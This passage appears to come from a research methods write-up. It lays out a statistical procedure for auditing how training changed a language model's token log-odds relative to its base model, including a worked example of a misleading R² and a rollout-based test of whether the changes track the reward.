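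1. Collect prefixes from solutions by both models and from ordinary text. Record both models' scores for every token, before any truncation or decoding temperature.
2. At each prefix, keep the ten most likely tokens under either model, and compute the log-odds of each against the base model's favourite.
3. Divide the prefixes into two groups, keeping all those from the same problem together. Estimate $k$ in one group by fitting a line through the origin to pairs with moderate old log-odds, for example between 0.5 and 3.
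4. Use $k$ to predict the new log-odds in the other group. Count the prefixes where the error exceeds a tolerance set in advance, and those where the favourite changed.
5. Repeat the analysis with a separate factor for each prefix.
6. As a control, run the same analysis on the base model at a known decoding temperature. It should recover the right factor with almost no error.

A high $R^2$ in step 3 is not enough to show that only the temperature changed. Suppose the old log-odds at four positions are 5, 2, 1 and 0.4, and the new ones are 5.2, 2.1, 1.1 and −1.5. A line through the origin has a slope of 1.02 and an $R^2$ of 0.90, because the strongest preference dominates the fit. But the preference at the fourth position has reversed, from 60% in favour of a token to 18%.

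Positions where one token is nearly certain should be counted separately, because they make up most of a text and their divergence reveals almost nothing about their log-odds. If the temperature fell by a third, log-odds of 4 and 8 would become 6 and 12. A reward could also raise these log-odds, since a wrong digit can spoil a solution, but the increase would depend on how much damage the wrong token does rather than on how unlikely it was before.

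An auditor can also test that explanation. At a sample of positions where the common factor fails, the auditor lets the base model continue many times from each of the two tokens and checks the final answers to estimate $f(a)$ and $f(b)$. If training raised the log-odds of $a$ over $b$ most where $a$ leads to correct answers much more often than $b$, the reward is a likely cause. If not, the departures may be side effects of training. A copy of the model trained for equally long with random rewards would show how large those side effects usually are.
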